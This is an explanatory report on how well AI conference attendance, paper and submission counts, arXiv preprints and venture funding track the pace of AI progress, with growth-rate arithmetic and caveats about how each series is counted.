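# Conference attendance, paper counts and venture funding as indicators of the pace of AI progress

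## What do these indicators measure?

Journalists, investors and researchers use conference attendance, paper counts and venture funding to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing. Attendance is how many people take part in the field's large research meetings, such as the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Paper counts cover the papers that researchers submit to such meetings, publish in journals, or post online as preprints, before or without peer review. Venture funding, which commercial trackers record, is the money that investors put into private companies in exchange for shares.

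Conference attendance, paper counts and venture funding measure how busy the field of AI is, which is separate from how quickly its systems are getting better. People usually infer faster progress from growth in these indicators, often without noticing that they are making an inference, and they may be right.

### Effort, output and capability

"Pace" can refer to the effort going into AI research, the research coming out, or the improvement in what AI systems can do. An input indicator measures effort, such as people, money or computing power. An output indicator measures what research produces, such as papers or patents. A capability measure describes what the systems can do, for instance their score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. These measures do not always rise together. A field can double its number of researchers without increasing its number of useful results,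 if those results have become harder to find. A company can train a much better system with the same staff and more chips, and publish nothing about it.

Paper counts are a crude indicator of research output because they give a minor paper the same weight as a major one. The historian Derek de Solla Price estimated in 1961 that science as a whole doubled about every 15 years, but that measures of higher-quality science doubled only every 20 years and measures of lower-quality science every 10. The growth rate therefore depends on the quality threshold for counting a paper. Counts also miss work that companies keep private. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details such as training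 code and dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

Venture funding is mostly an input to AI progress, because start-ups spend part of it on researchers and computing. It also reflects investors' expectations of what companies will earn, so it can jump when their mood changes, before start-ups have hired any researchers with the money.

Conference attendance is harder to classify. It measures participation and interest. It also gives a rough count of AI researchers, but students, recruiters and people who are merely curious attend too, so it is best treated as a weak input indicator.

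These indicators only partly measure the main inputs to AI progress. In a 2014 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick named those inputs as funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher years". In a footnote they added theory imported from other fields, such as statistics. Attendance figures are not adjusted for quality, and venture funding is only one source of money. None of the popular series measures computing power directly, although Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

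### Two measures of what systems can do

One way to measure capability is by the length of task a system can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does this. METR takes over a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a human expert, in most cases by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is stricter, since it is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

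A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much sooner. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which matters for the newest models.

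The Epoch Capabilities Index is designed to compare models over longer periods than a single benchmark allows. According to the research institute Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a chain of such comparisons links old tests to new ones. A model gets a higher index value by doing well on harder benchmarks.

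The units of this scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Epoch AI calls a value on its own "an abstract number", which has meaning only when converted back into the score that a model with that value would probably get on a particular benchmark.

### Indicators, timelines and the order of events

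*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) uses "indicator" for a variable whose past data a forecaster can extrapolate to learn about future progress. Its best example is from the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the top chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997.

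Russell and Norvig predicted chess ratings by extrapolating earlier chess ratings. But a forecaster who extrapolates conference attendance or venture funding needs a further argument to get from that trend to what AI systems will be able to do.

Part of that argument is about whether the indicators lead or lag AI progress. A leading indicator changes before the thing it is used to predict, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Each of the popular series could plausibly do either. Venture funding might pay for research that improves systems a few years later, or a striking new product might attract the funding. Papers might contain the ideas behind the next generation of models, or thousands of them might study a model that a company has already released. A lagging indicator is of little use to a forecaster who can look at capability directly.

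The forecast is usually an AI timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. For example, a forecaster might put 10% on arrival by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, with the remaining 20% on later dates or never. People often quote only the middle date, which leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. The level has to be specific enough for someone to check whether AI has reached it. In a 2016 study of timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser argued for forecasting what machines can do rather than how they do it, partly because the economic incentives are for the capability and not for any particular technical route to it. On that view, conference attendance is relevant to a timeline only through its connection with capability.

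### Growth and acceleration

Different sources give growth over different spans, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. For a series that moves from a start value to an end value over a number of years:

annual growth g = (end / start)^(1/years) − 1

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the doubling time is in years. MIRI's publication figures are an example. The number of AI publications in Microsoft Academic Search, then a large database of papers, at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. Doubling in five years means growth of 2^(1/5) − 1, or 14.9% a year. A 50% rise in five years means 1.5^(1/5) − 1, or 8.4% a year, with a doubling time of 8.5 years. The annual growth rate fell by more than a third, though the number of papers kept rising.

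Published growth rates and doubling times do not always agree. MIRI repeats a US National Science Foundation estimate that the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 3.3% a year and so would double in 23 years. The formula gives 21. For China, the foundation gives growth of 10.8% a year and a doubling time of 8 years, but the formula gives just under 7. Percentage increases over long periods are also easy to misread. One of the foundation's budget lines for AI and related work rose by 530% between 1996 and 2011, which means it multiplied by 6.3, not 5.3. Its growth averaged 13% a year but was uneven, with a single jump of 60% in 2003.

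Steady exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration. Suppose a conference draws 10,000 people and grows by 15% every year. It gains 1,500 people in the first year and about 5,300 in the tenth. The attendance chart curves upwards and every year sets a record, but the growth rate is still 15%. For forecasting, acceleration means that the growth rate rises and the doubling time shortens. On a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes, steady growth appears as a straight line and acceleration as an upward bend.

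A forecaster who already expected 15% growth learns nothing new from the tenth record in a row, even though the conference is adding more people in absolute terms (5,300, up from 1,500). A year of 30% growth, or of none, would be informative.

The same test applies to capability. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time of the 50% time horizon at about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024. A constant seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 every year, which is steady growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a possible rate for 2024 of one doubling every four months, which multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year and would be an acceleration from the earlier rate.

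The Capabilities Index has an arbitrary zero point, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, and a doubling time would be meaningless. Steady progress on this scale is a constant gain in points each year, and acceleration is an increase in that yearly gain. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The comparable rate for models without that ability was 6 points a year. The same progress can appear as a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in the time horizon, so "AI is accelerating" has no clear meaning without a stated scale.

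### Where the practice comes from

Well before the current interest in AI, forecasters counted papers to see where a technology was heading. In *Innovation forecasting*, Watts and Porter (1997) matched each stage of a technology's life to a source where it should appear: basic research in a science citation database, applied research in an engineering database, development in patents, application in newspapers, and effects on society in the business and popular press. They expected a topic to rise and decline in basic science, then do the same in the more applied sources. On this scheme, a count of science papers is a leading indicator of patents and products. It shows what stage a technology has reached, but not how well the technology will work.

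The expected order does not hold reliably. *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle* (Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen, 2011) looked up the year in which each of three technologies was first named in a title or headline in four databases.

| Technology | Science papers | Engineering papers | US patents | News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser cladding (a metal coating process) | 1980 | 1981 | 1993 | 2006 |
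| Biodiesel | 1992 | 1992 | 1995 | 1992 |
| Blue light-emitting diode | 1975 | 1976 | 1988 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding followed the predicted sequence. Järvenpää and colleagues attribute this to its origin in a scientific opportunity. Biodiesel grew out of conventional technology, and there was demand for blue diodes long before anyone knew how to make good ones. Three cases and a search for first appearances are limited evidence, and different search terms might change some of the dates, but they do show that the assumption that papers come before products needs checking for each technology.

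In a 2014 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser and Sinick brought this kind of counting to AI timelines. They wanted to know how much research had gone into AI progress so far, to help predict future progress. They tried measuring it by researchers, journals, publications, conferences, organisations, prizes and funding, and compared each with the total for computer science. Most of the ratios were near 10%: 8% of journals, about 10% of publications and conferences, 13% of Turing Awards, and roughly 9% of the relevant US science funding. For organisations the ratio was 63%, or 192% when they included neighbouring subjects such as computer vision, and they could not explain why. They described the exercise as "quick and dirty", warned that the counts captured quantity more than quality, and made no meaningful estimate of how fast the number of AI researchers was growing.

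The AI Index turned the tracking of these indicators into an annual publication and separated activity from performance from the start. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) lists conference attendance and venture investment under "Volume of Activity", the "how much" of the field, while "Technical Performance" covers the "how good". Yoav Shoham, who co-wrote the report, acknowledged that its data on venture funds could be expanded to include government and corporate investment, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*.

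The 2017 edition also included an experimental composite, the AI Vibrancy Index, which combined published papers, course enrolment and venture investment but had no measure of performance. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described it as a gauge of enthusiasm and noted that the index and venture investment had both dipped slightly. According to Stanford News, the same edition showed image and speech recognition approaching or passing human level. This is an early case of activity and capability moving in different directions, though one small dip is weak evidence.

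By Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019), "vibrancy" had come to refer to the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares activity across countries. The 2026 edition still covers publications and patents in one chapter and technical performance in another.

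## How fast has conference attendance grown?

NeurIPS is the largest AI research conference. The fact sheet for its 2025 meeting lists attendance for every year since 2010 (NeurIPS, 2025). The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Year | Place | Attendance | Change on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Vancouver | 1,354 | |
| 2011 | Granada | 1,452 | +7% |
| 2012 | Lake Tahoe | 1,676 | +15% |
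| 2013 | Lake Tahoe | 1,994 | +19% |
| 2014 | Montreal | 2,581 | +29% |
| 2015 | Montreal | 3,852 | +49% |
| 2016 | Barcelona | 5,231 | +36% |
| 2017 | Long Beach | 8,008 | +53% |
| 2018 | Montreal | 8,648 | +8% |
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 | +50% |
| 2020 | Virtual | 22,823 | +76% |
| 2021 | Virtual | 17,091 | −25% |
| 2022 | New Orleans | 15,390 | −10% |
| 2023 | New Orleans | 16,382 | +6% |
| 2024 | Vancouver (hybrid) | 19,756 | +21% |
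| 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | about 26,382 | +34% |

Attendance grew by about 22% a year from 2010 to 2025, doubling every 3.5 years on average. Growth slowed from about 29% a year between 2010 and 2019, when attendance doubled every 2.8 years, to 12.5% a year between 2019 and 2025, when it took almost six years to double. The conference still added more people in the later period (13,382 in six years, against 11,646 in the previous nine).

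The growth rate after 2019 depends heavily on the starting year. Attendance grew about 20% a year from the 2022 New Orleans meeting to 2025, but only 3% a year from the 2020 virtual meeting. Yearly growth since 2022 was 6%, 21% and then 34%, which looks like acceleration, but three changes are not many and the last one has other problems. The best starting year is probably 2019, because it was the last before the virtual meetings.

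### The 2026 meetings

NeurIPS has no attendance total for 2026 yet because this year's meeting runs from 6 to 13 December, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). Three other large conferences have already met, and their attendance trends differ.

Attendance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) almost tripled in a year. ICML (2026) reports 20,456 people in person and 2,333 online in Seoul, compared with a little over 8,000 in total in Vancouver the year before. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) also grew, with a record 12,200 registrants in Denver (CVPR, 2026), about 30% above the 2025 figure in the AI Index. Attendance at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) fell by 11%. ICLR (2026) lists 9,954 participants in Rio de Janeiro, down from 11,137 in Singapore.

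Together the three conferences gained about 16,400 people, a rise of 58%, but any boom in 2026 was limited to one conference in one city. ICML accounts for 90% of the gain, while the other two together grew by 8%.

A single year can change the average growth rate substantially. ICML's attendance grew by about 16% a year from 2017 to 2025, but including 2026 raises the average to 28%.

### What the AI Index total contains

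The AI Index is the usual source for a single attendance figure covering the whole field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 101,120 attendees at selected conferences in 2025. NeurIPS accounted for 26% of that total, and NeurIPS, ICLR and CVPR together accounted for 46%. The six smallest conferences accounted for just over 2%, so attendance at all six could double without much effect on the total.

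The report's text names 16 conferences and omits ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the charts show ACL with 6,330 attendees. The charted figures add up to 101,140, which matches the total apart from rounding. Without ACL, they add up to only 94,810, so the total covers 17 conferences. Our World in Data's *Number of attendees* (2026), a data file drawn from the same report, also includes ACL.

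Totals from different editions of the AI Index are not safely comparable, because the conferences covered have also changed. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which used the previous edition, put the number of conferences at thirteen.

The International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), which drew 7,730 people in 2025, also distorts year-to-year growth because it meets only in odd years. If all other conferences stayed the same size, total attendance would fall by 7.6% in 2026 and rise by 8.3% in 2027. Comparing odd years with odd years or leaving ICCV out avoids this.

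The total also counts attendances rather than people, so a researcher who goes to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in the same year is counted three times.

### Registrations and people present

The NeurIPS fact sheet lists "Total Registrants" for 2025 and "Past Attendance" for earlier years. These may be two names for the same measure, or they may differ, since some people register but don't attend.

The parts of the 2025 figure also don't add up. NeurIPS lists approximately 24,500 people in San Diego, 463 in Mexico City and 2,366 online. The sum is 27,329, which is 947 more than the stated total. Rounding in the San Diego figure could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The stated total is also exactly 10,000 more than the 2023 figure, which might be a coincidence or a copying error. Using the sum instead would raise the growth rate since 2019 only slightly, from 12.5% to 13.2% a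 year, but would raise growth between 2024 and 2025 from 34% to 38%.

ICML labels its 2026 numbers as both registrations and total attendance on the same page. They date from the opening day, and ICML warns that they may change. Within a day, on 7 July, it announced "over 20,000 in-person attendees" in a post that AIhub (2026), a site about AI research, reproduced. That figure evidently counts registrations as attendees.

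Publication rules also tie registrations to papers. ICML (2026) let authors skip the meeting in Seoul but required at least one registration for each paper whose authors stayed away. ICML accepted 6,552 papers, so this kind of rule could account for up to 29% of its registrations, or less if one person covered several papers. Attendance and paper counts are therefore not independent evidence, because accepting more papers tends to raise attendance even if interest in the field has not grown.

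### Virtual and hybrid years

The most misleading attendance figure in the AI Index series is ICML's for 2021. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) gave 29,540 attendees, a third of the total for that year. According to a footnote, ICML had used the number of session visitors as a proxy for attendance.

The change of unit explains the spike better than the 2026 edition's suggestion that it was "likely due to the conference being held virtually". ICML was virtual in both 2020 and 2021, but its own count fell from 10,806 participants to 8,863. The charted figure is 3.3 times ICML's own, which is about what a count of session visitors would produce if each participant visited about three sessions.

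Fifteen conferences have charted figures in both the 2022 and 2026 editions. Their combined attendance grew by 2.6% a year between 2021 and 2025 if ICML's session visitors are counted, but by 10% a year if ICML's own figure is used instead.

Other conferences changed how they counted attendance less dramatically. The robotics conference IROS let people watch its 2020 meeting online for up to three months, which raised its numbers. AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting agents, counted users of its online platform in 2020 and registrants in 2021. Organisers told Stanford HAI that exact attendance was hard to measure at virtual meetings, and Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing attendance over time.

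Attendance at hybrid meetings is easier to interpret when the organisers publish separate in-person and online counts. ICML had 4,893 in-person participants in 2022, still 25% below the 6,483 who attended in 2019. Another 2,210 took part online, bringing the 2022 total to 7,103, which was above the pre-pandemic figure.

### Venues, ticket limits and split sites

In 2026, ICML sold out its general registration for the first time. The organisers capped in-person attendance just below the venue's legal limit, reserving some places for authors of accepted papers, sponsors and workshop organisers, but did not cap virtual registration. The in-person figure of 20,456 is therefore a lower bound on how many people wanted to come, and partly reflects the capacity of the COEX convention centre. Attendance could fall at a later meeting in a smaller venue even if demand rises.

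Capacity limits can also make growth look uneven if they restrict attendance one year and are relaxed the next. NeurIPS attendance rose 8% in 2018 and 50% in 2019, which fits this pattern. But NeurIPS doesn't list venue capacities with these figures, so this explanation is only a guess.

Some conferences are now held in several cities. NeurIPS had a second site in Mexico City in 2025, but it made little difference because it had under 2% of the registrants. The change is bigger in 2026, with a main site in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris. Under its registration rules, NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place for the presenting author of each accepted paper, sells places to the public in order of application, and keeps a separate, partly randomised waiting list for each city.

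Authors who registered for one city must cancel and register again if NeurIPS assigns their paper to another. A total that included cancelled registrations would count those people twice.

NeurIPS (2026) reopened public registration for Sydney and Atlanta after working through the authors and the waiting lists, so those two sites still had room then, unlike ICML. Any total NeurIPS publishes after December will reflect three venues and a shorter journey for many participants. A rise over 2025 would partly result from the new format.

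### Location and visas

ICLR shows the effect of location most clearly because it moves between continents. It had 5,200 participants at its virtual meeting in 2022, 3,758 in Kigali in 2023, 6,533 in Vienna in 2024 and 11,137 in Singapore in 2025, before the drop to 9,954 in Rio. Interest in the field is unlikely to have fallen by 28% in 2023, risen by about 70% in each of the next two years and then fallen again.

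In 2026, submissions to ICLR rose by 68% while participation fell. ICLR does not give reasons for the fall, but distance and travel costs seem a likelier cause than a loss of interest. Only 377 participants came from Brazil, the host country, compared with 2,375 from the United States and 1,804 from China, so most either travelled a long way or took part online, as 29% did.

Strict visa rules reduce the number of people present at a conference, but they can leave the registration count too high. ICLR (2026) issued invitation letters only to people who had already registered to attend in person, and ICML told visa applicants to register before asking for a letter. Applicants who are refused a visa are therefore still counted as registered unless they cancel.

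### Recruiters and exhibitors

Large conferences are also trade fairs and job markets. Registration types at CVPR (2025) included exhibit staff, day passes for only the exhibition hall, complimentary places, and tickets for only workshops and tutorials. Its 2026 meeting had 118 exhibitors, more than a quarter of them there for the first time. CVPR's announcement does not break down the 12,200 registrants by type, so it does not show how many were researchers.

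NeurIPS also runs an exposition alongside its research programme, and its registration form lets participants tell sponsors that they are looking for a job (NeurIPS, 2026). Recruiting and exhibiting mostly reflect how much companies want to hire and sell, so they could rise quickly in an investment boom even if the number of researchers barely changed.

### What a cleaned series can support

Counting only in-person attendees from 2019 onward removes the virtual years and most of the changes in counting methods. It does not correct for the effects of location, venue capacity or recruiters on attendance.

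| Conference | In person, 2019 | In person, latest | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | 13,000 | 24,963 (2025) | 11.5% | 6.4 years |
| ICLR | 2,600 | 7,054 (2026) | 15% | 4.9 years |
| ICML | 6,483 | 20,456 (2026) | 18% | 4.2 years |

The growth rate in the ICML row depends almost entirely on attendance in Seoul. If the series stopped in 2025, when about 7,600 people attended in person, the rate would be under 3% a year. Attendance at the fifteen conferences grew 10% a year from 2021 to 2025. That figure is a useful check because no single city dominates it, though it mixes online and in-person attendance.

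On this evidence, the community around AI research, including students and recruiters, has probably grown by 10% to 18% a year since the pandemic, more slowly than NeurIPS grew in the 2010s. The attendance series doesn't measure the size of that community, because it counts some people several times and misses everyone who doesn't attend. Stanford HAI described attendance in 2022 as an indication of "broader industrial and academic interest" in a field, which is about as much as the data can support. A trend over five years or more is a reasonably informative measure of that interest, but a one-year change at one conference is weak evidence, especially if the conference has just moved to another continent.

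## How many AI papers are there?

Researchers publish between 20,000 and 260,000 AI papers a year, depending on what counts as one. Some counts cover every publication in a database, and others only selective conferences. Estimates of growth vary even more. The broadest count has risen by about 9% a year since 2013, while submissions to one leading conference have roughly tripled in a single year. Submission counts can include the same paper several times if its authors submit it to one conference after another.

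### Publications in databases

Stanford HAI's AI Index has the broadest count in regular use, with about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The count grew by an average of 8.8% a year over that period, doubling in just over eight years. Growth in 2024 was slower, at 6.3%.

Scientific publishing as a whole is growing too, which accounts for a little over a third of the increase in AI publications. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021) puts the long-run growth of scientific publications at 4.1% a year, or a doubling about every 17 years. At that rate, the 102,000 AI publications of 2013 would have become about 159,000 by 2024. The actual number grew about twice as fast. The comparison is rough, because the 4.1% is an average over several centuries.

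The number of AI publications is much less certain than its growth rate, because Stanford HAI has changed the AI Index's counting method twice since 2023. The 2023 and 2024 editions used data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but CSET changed its databases and its way of identifying AI papers between the two. The 2025 edition switched to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The growth rates below are calculated from each edition's own figures.

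| Edition | Source | First year | Last year | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | CSET | 200,000 (2010) | almost 500,000 (2021) | 8.7% |
| 2024 | CSET, revised | 88,000 (2010) | 240,000 (2022) | 8.7% |
| 2025 | OpenAlex | 102,000 (2013) | 242,000 (2023) | 9.0% |
| 2026 | OpenAlex | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 8.8% |

The figure for 2010 fell by more than half from one edition to the next. Someone who compared the 2021 total in the 2023 edition with the 2024 total in the 2026 edition would conclude that AI research had nearly halved in three years. The growth rate barely changed between editions, though, so 9% a year is more believable than any of the totals. The editions cover many of the same papers, so they are not fully independent evidence for that rate.

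The totals depend heavily on the method used to decide which papers are about AI. Stanford HAI uses an automatic classifier that matches details such as a paper's title and abstract to a list of 15,000 computer science topics. It looks first for exact matches, then for related wording, and finally filters out topics that don't fit with the rest. A looser rule for related wording would include more papers that only touch on AI.

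The classifier can also give a paper several topics, so the topic counts for 2024 add up to about 529,000, twice the number of papers. They include 196,000 papers on machine learning and 118,000 on computer vision. Stanford HAI reports that machine learning makes up 37% of AI research, but that figure is its share of the topic labels. About 76% of the papers have the machine learning label.

Language and missing data also affect the count. The AI Index covers only English-language publications, so it leaves out work published in Chinese, for example. OpenAlex also had no record of any author's country for 39% of the AI publications of 2024. Stanford HAI thinks this share jumped because the database's coverage changed, so a country's apparent decline in 2024 may be partly due to missing data.

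### Conference papers

The AI Index count is broad partly because it mixes different types of publication. In 2024 it included about 124,000 journal papers, 62,000 conference papers and 63,000 papers in repositories such as arXiv, where researchers post preprints. These and the smaller categories add up to about 264,000, which is 6,000 more than the stated total. The text also gives journals a 62.8% share, but their share is 47% when calculated from the charted numbers.

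AI researchers publish much of their most prominent work at conferences, yet conference papers are one of the slower-growing parts of the index. Their number rose from about 37,000 in 2013 to 62,000 in 2024, or 4.7% a year, which is not much faster than science in general. Their share of the index fell from 36.6% to 23.8% over the same period. Some of this slow growth is probably an artefact of delayed records. Papers often appear in a repository first, and Stanford HAI warns that the database may take time to record where they were eventually published, so the latest conference figures are likely to rise.

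A count restricted to selective conferences is much smaller and grows faster. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used CSRankings, a database that links computer science faculty to their papers at leading conferences. They counted 21,400 AI papers from 2024, a twelfth of the AI Index total. They fitted an exponential curve to the past decade and projected more than 65,000 papers by 2030, or growth of about 20% a year.

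This projection assumes that the conferences will keep growing at the same percentage rate. CSRankings is also a poor measure of work by companies because it tracks faculty. Comparison with the AI Index shows that the leading conferences have grown faster than AI publishing as a whole, so counting only their papers overstates the growth of the field.

### Submissions to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML

Submission counts are more current than publication counts, because organisers know them within days of a deadline, and they also show the steepest growth. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), authors sent 9,122 papers to NeurIPS in 2021. The number had reached 21,575 by 2025, and a year later it was 30,709. Submissions rose 42% from 2025 to 2026 and an average of 27% a year from 2021 to 2026, a rate that doubles them in just under three years. The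 2026 figure comes from a news page of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, which had papers at the conference.

The starting year affects these averages, as it does with attendance. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, the conference had 9,467 submissions in 2020, more than in 2021. Submissions therefore grew 24% a year from 2021 to 2025, but 18% a year from 2020 to 2025. The 2025 figure covers only the main track, because NeurIPS handles dataset papers and position papers separately. Comparing a 2025 total for all tracks with a main-track figure from an earlier year would overstate growth.

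ICLR has grown faster than NeurIPS. It received 11,603 submissions for its 2025 meeting and 19,525 for 2026. For earlier years, *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, an anonymous forum post by root, lists 4,955 submissions in 2023 and 7,304 in 2024. This is a weak source, but its later figures are within 1.5% of the official ones. On these numbers, submissions grew 47% in 2024, about 60% in 2025 and 68% in 2026, so growth has accelerated.

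Submissions look set to jump much more for ICLR 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing a news report in *Nature*, expect them to exceed 60,000, about three times the previous year's number. Hiemstra (2026) gave the same figure in a social media post and shared AI researcher Denny Zhou's claim that the meeting had received more submissions than all earlier ICLR meetings combined.

The description of Zhou's table in that post seems to contain an error, because it gives 55,972 submissions for 2026, nearly three times the official count. Submissions to the four meetings from 2023 to 2026 add up to about 43,400, so 55,972 is more likely to be the total for all meetings since 2013. If so, it supports Zhou's claim, because 60,000 is slightly more than that total. The 60,000 is still provisional. ICLR's final count for 2026 included only valid submissions in the correct format, and applying the same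 rule in 2027 could reduce the number.

ICML's submission count is less certain. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a post on the academic blog argmin, puts submissions to the 2026 meeting at over 33,000, without specifying whether this includes incomplete or withdrawn papers. ICML accepted 6,552 papers, which would mean an acceptance rate below 20%. The blog's author expected 20% to 25%, so the number of valid submissions may have been lower.

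The year in a conference's name can be later than the year in which authors submit their papers. ICLR 2026 was reviewing papers in October 2025, and authors submitted papers for ICLR 2027 during 2026. The jump to 60,000 therefore happened in the same calendar year as NeurIPS 2026. The latest AI Index figure, 6.3% growth, is for 2024, so it does not contradict a jump two years later.

The difference in years explains only part of the gap, however. Between 2023 and 2024, AI publications rose 6.3%, while submissions to ICLR rose by about 60%.

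### Submitted, reviewed or accepted

The number of papers at ICLR 2026 depends on the stage at which one counts. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers rejected 779 of them without full review for breaking rules, and authors withdrew 5,042. A total of 13,763 papers received a decision, and 5,355 were accepted. ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions, and the rate among papers that received a decision was 39%.

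The official numbers are slightly inconsistent. The papers that the organisers decided on or rejected early, plus those withdrawn, add up to 59 more than the stated total, and ICLR's fact sheet lists 5,357 acceptances instead of 5,355. Paper Copilot, an independent tracker, lists 19,809 submissions and 903 early rejections in its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. These differences are too small to affect a growth rate.

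The choice between submissions and acceptances matters much more. ICLR's submissions rose by 68% in 2026, but its accepted papers rose by 45%, because the acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%. At NeurIPS, submissions grew by 42% and accepted papers by 49%, because the acceptance rate rose slightly, from 24.5% to 25.7%. The number of accepted papers depends on how many places the organisers decide to offer as well as on how much research people do.

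### Preprints on arXiv

Preprint counts are the most current, and they have also risen sharply. ArXiv, the largest preprint repository, received 9,869 manuscripts in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to The Insider. Submissions took about eight years to double, then about two to double again. These totals cover all of arXiv's subjects, including physics and mathematics. Gault (2026) also reports the recent doubling and writes that moderators are struggling to keep up.

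Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* counts 270,685 submissions from January to September 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. September was unusually busy, with 40,000 submissions, about 40% above the January to August average of roughly 28,800 a month. The 30% rise over nine months is therefore a better guide to the trend than September's record.

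The AI category grew much faster than the rest of arXiv. *No. 028* (Torres, 2026) summarises an arXiv announcement that the category grew about sixfold in two years, which would mean doubling every nine months at a constant rate. *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction in an exponentially growing knowledge network* (Krenn and colleagues, 2023) found slower growth in an earlier period, with the number of AI papers on arXiv doubling about every 23 months, or growing by 44% a year. That result predates most of the current surge.

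The two doubling times are not directly comparable. Krenn and colleagues combined several arXiv categories, including machine learning, while the sixfold rise is for the AI category alone. Authors choose a category when they submit, so some of the rise could come from papers that would once have been filed elsewhere. ArXiv's recent figures also include manuscripts that moderators later reject.

The main counts give very different speeds:

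| Count | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scientific publications | Long run | 4.1% | 17 years |
| AI conference papers in the AI Index | 2013–2024 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| All AI publications in the AI Index | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2021–2026 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| arXiv manuscripts, all subjects | September 2024–September 2026 | 40% | 2.1 years |
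| ICLR submissions | 2025–2026 | 68% | 1.3 years |
| arXiv manuscripts, AI category | September 2024–September 2026 | about 145% | 9 months |
| ICLR submissions, provisional | 2026–2027 | about 207% | 7 months |

The fastest growth rates come from the shortest and most recent periods, and from counts of submissions, which are open to anyone and not yet reviewed. No count of published papers for 2026 exists yet, so it is unclear how much of the surge in submissions will become published research. AI tools that make papers easier to write are one likely cause of the surge.

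### Papers counted more than once

A publication database should list a finished paper once, but a paper submitted to three conferences in turn appears in three submission counts. Resubmission is common enough that Chen and colleagues list it as a strain on reviewers, and ICLR mentions junior researchers with a backlog of good papers to resubmit after poor reviews. None of the organisers' figures separates new papers from resubmissions.

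A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that each submission has the same chance p of acceptance, and that authors give up after n attempts. The average number of submissions per paper is then:

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

If a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each attempt and gets up to three attempts, it is submitted 2.3 times on average. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS received about 83,000 submissions in total for their 2026 meetings, if the blog's figure for ICML is right. On these assumptions, those submissions would represent only about 36,000 different papers.

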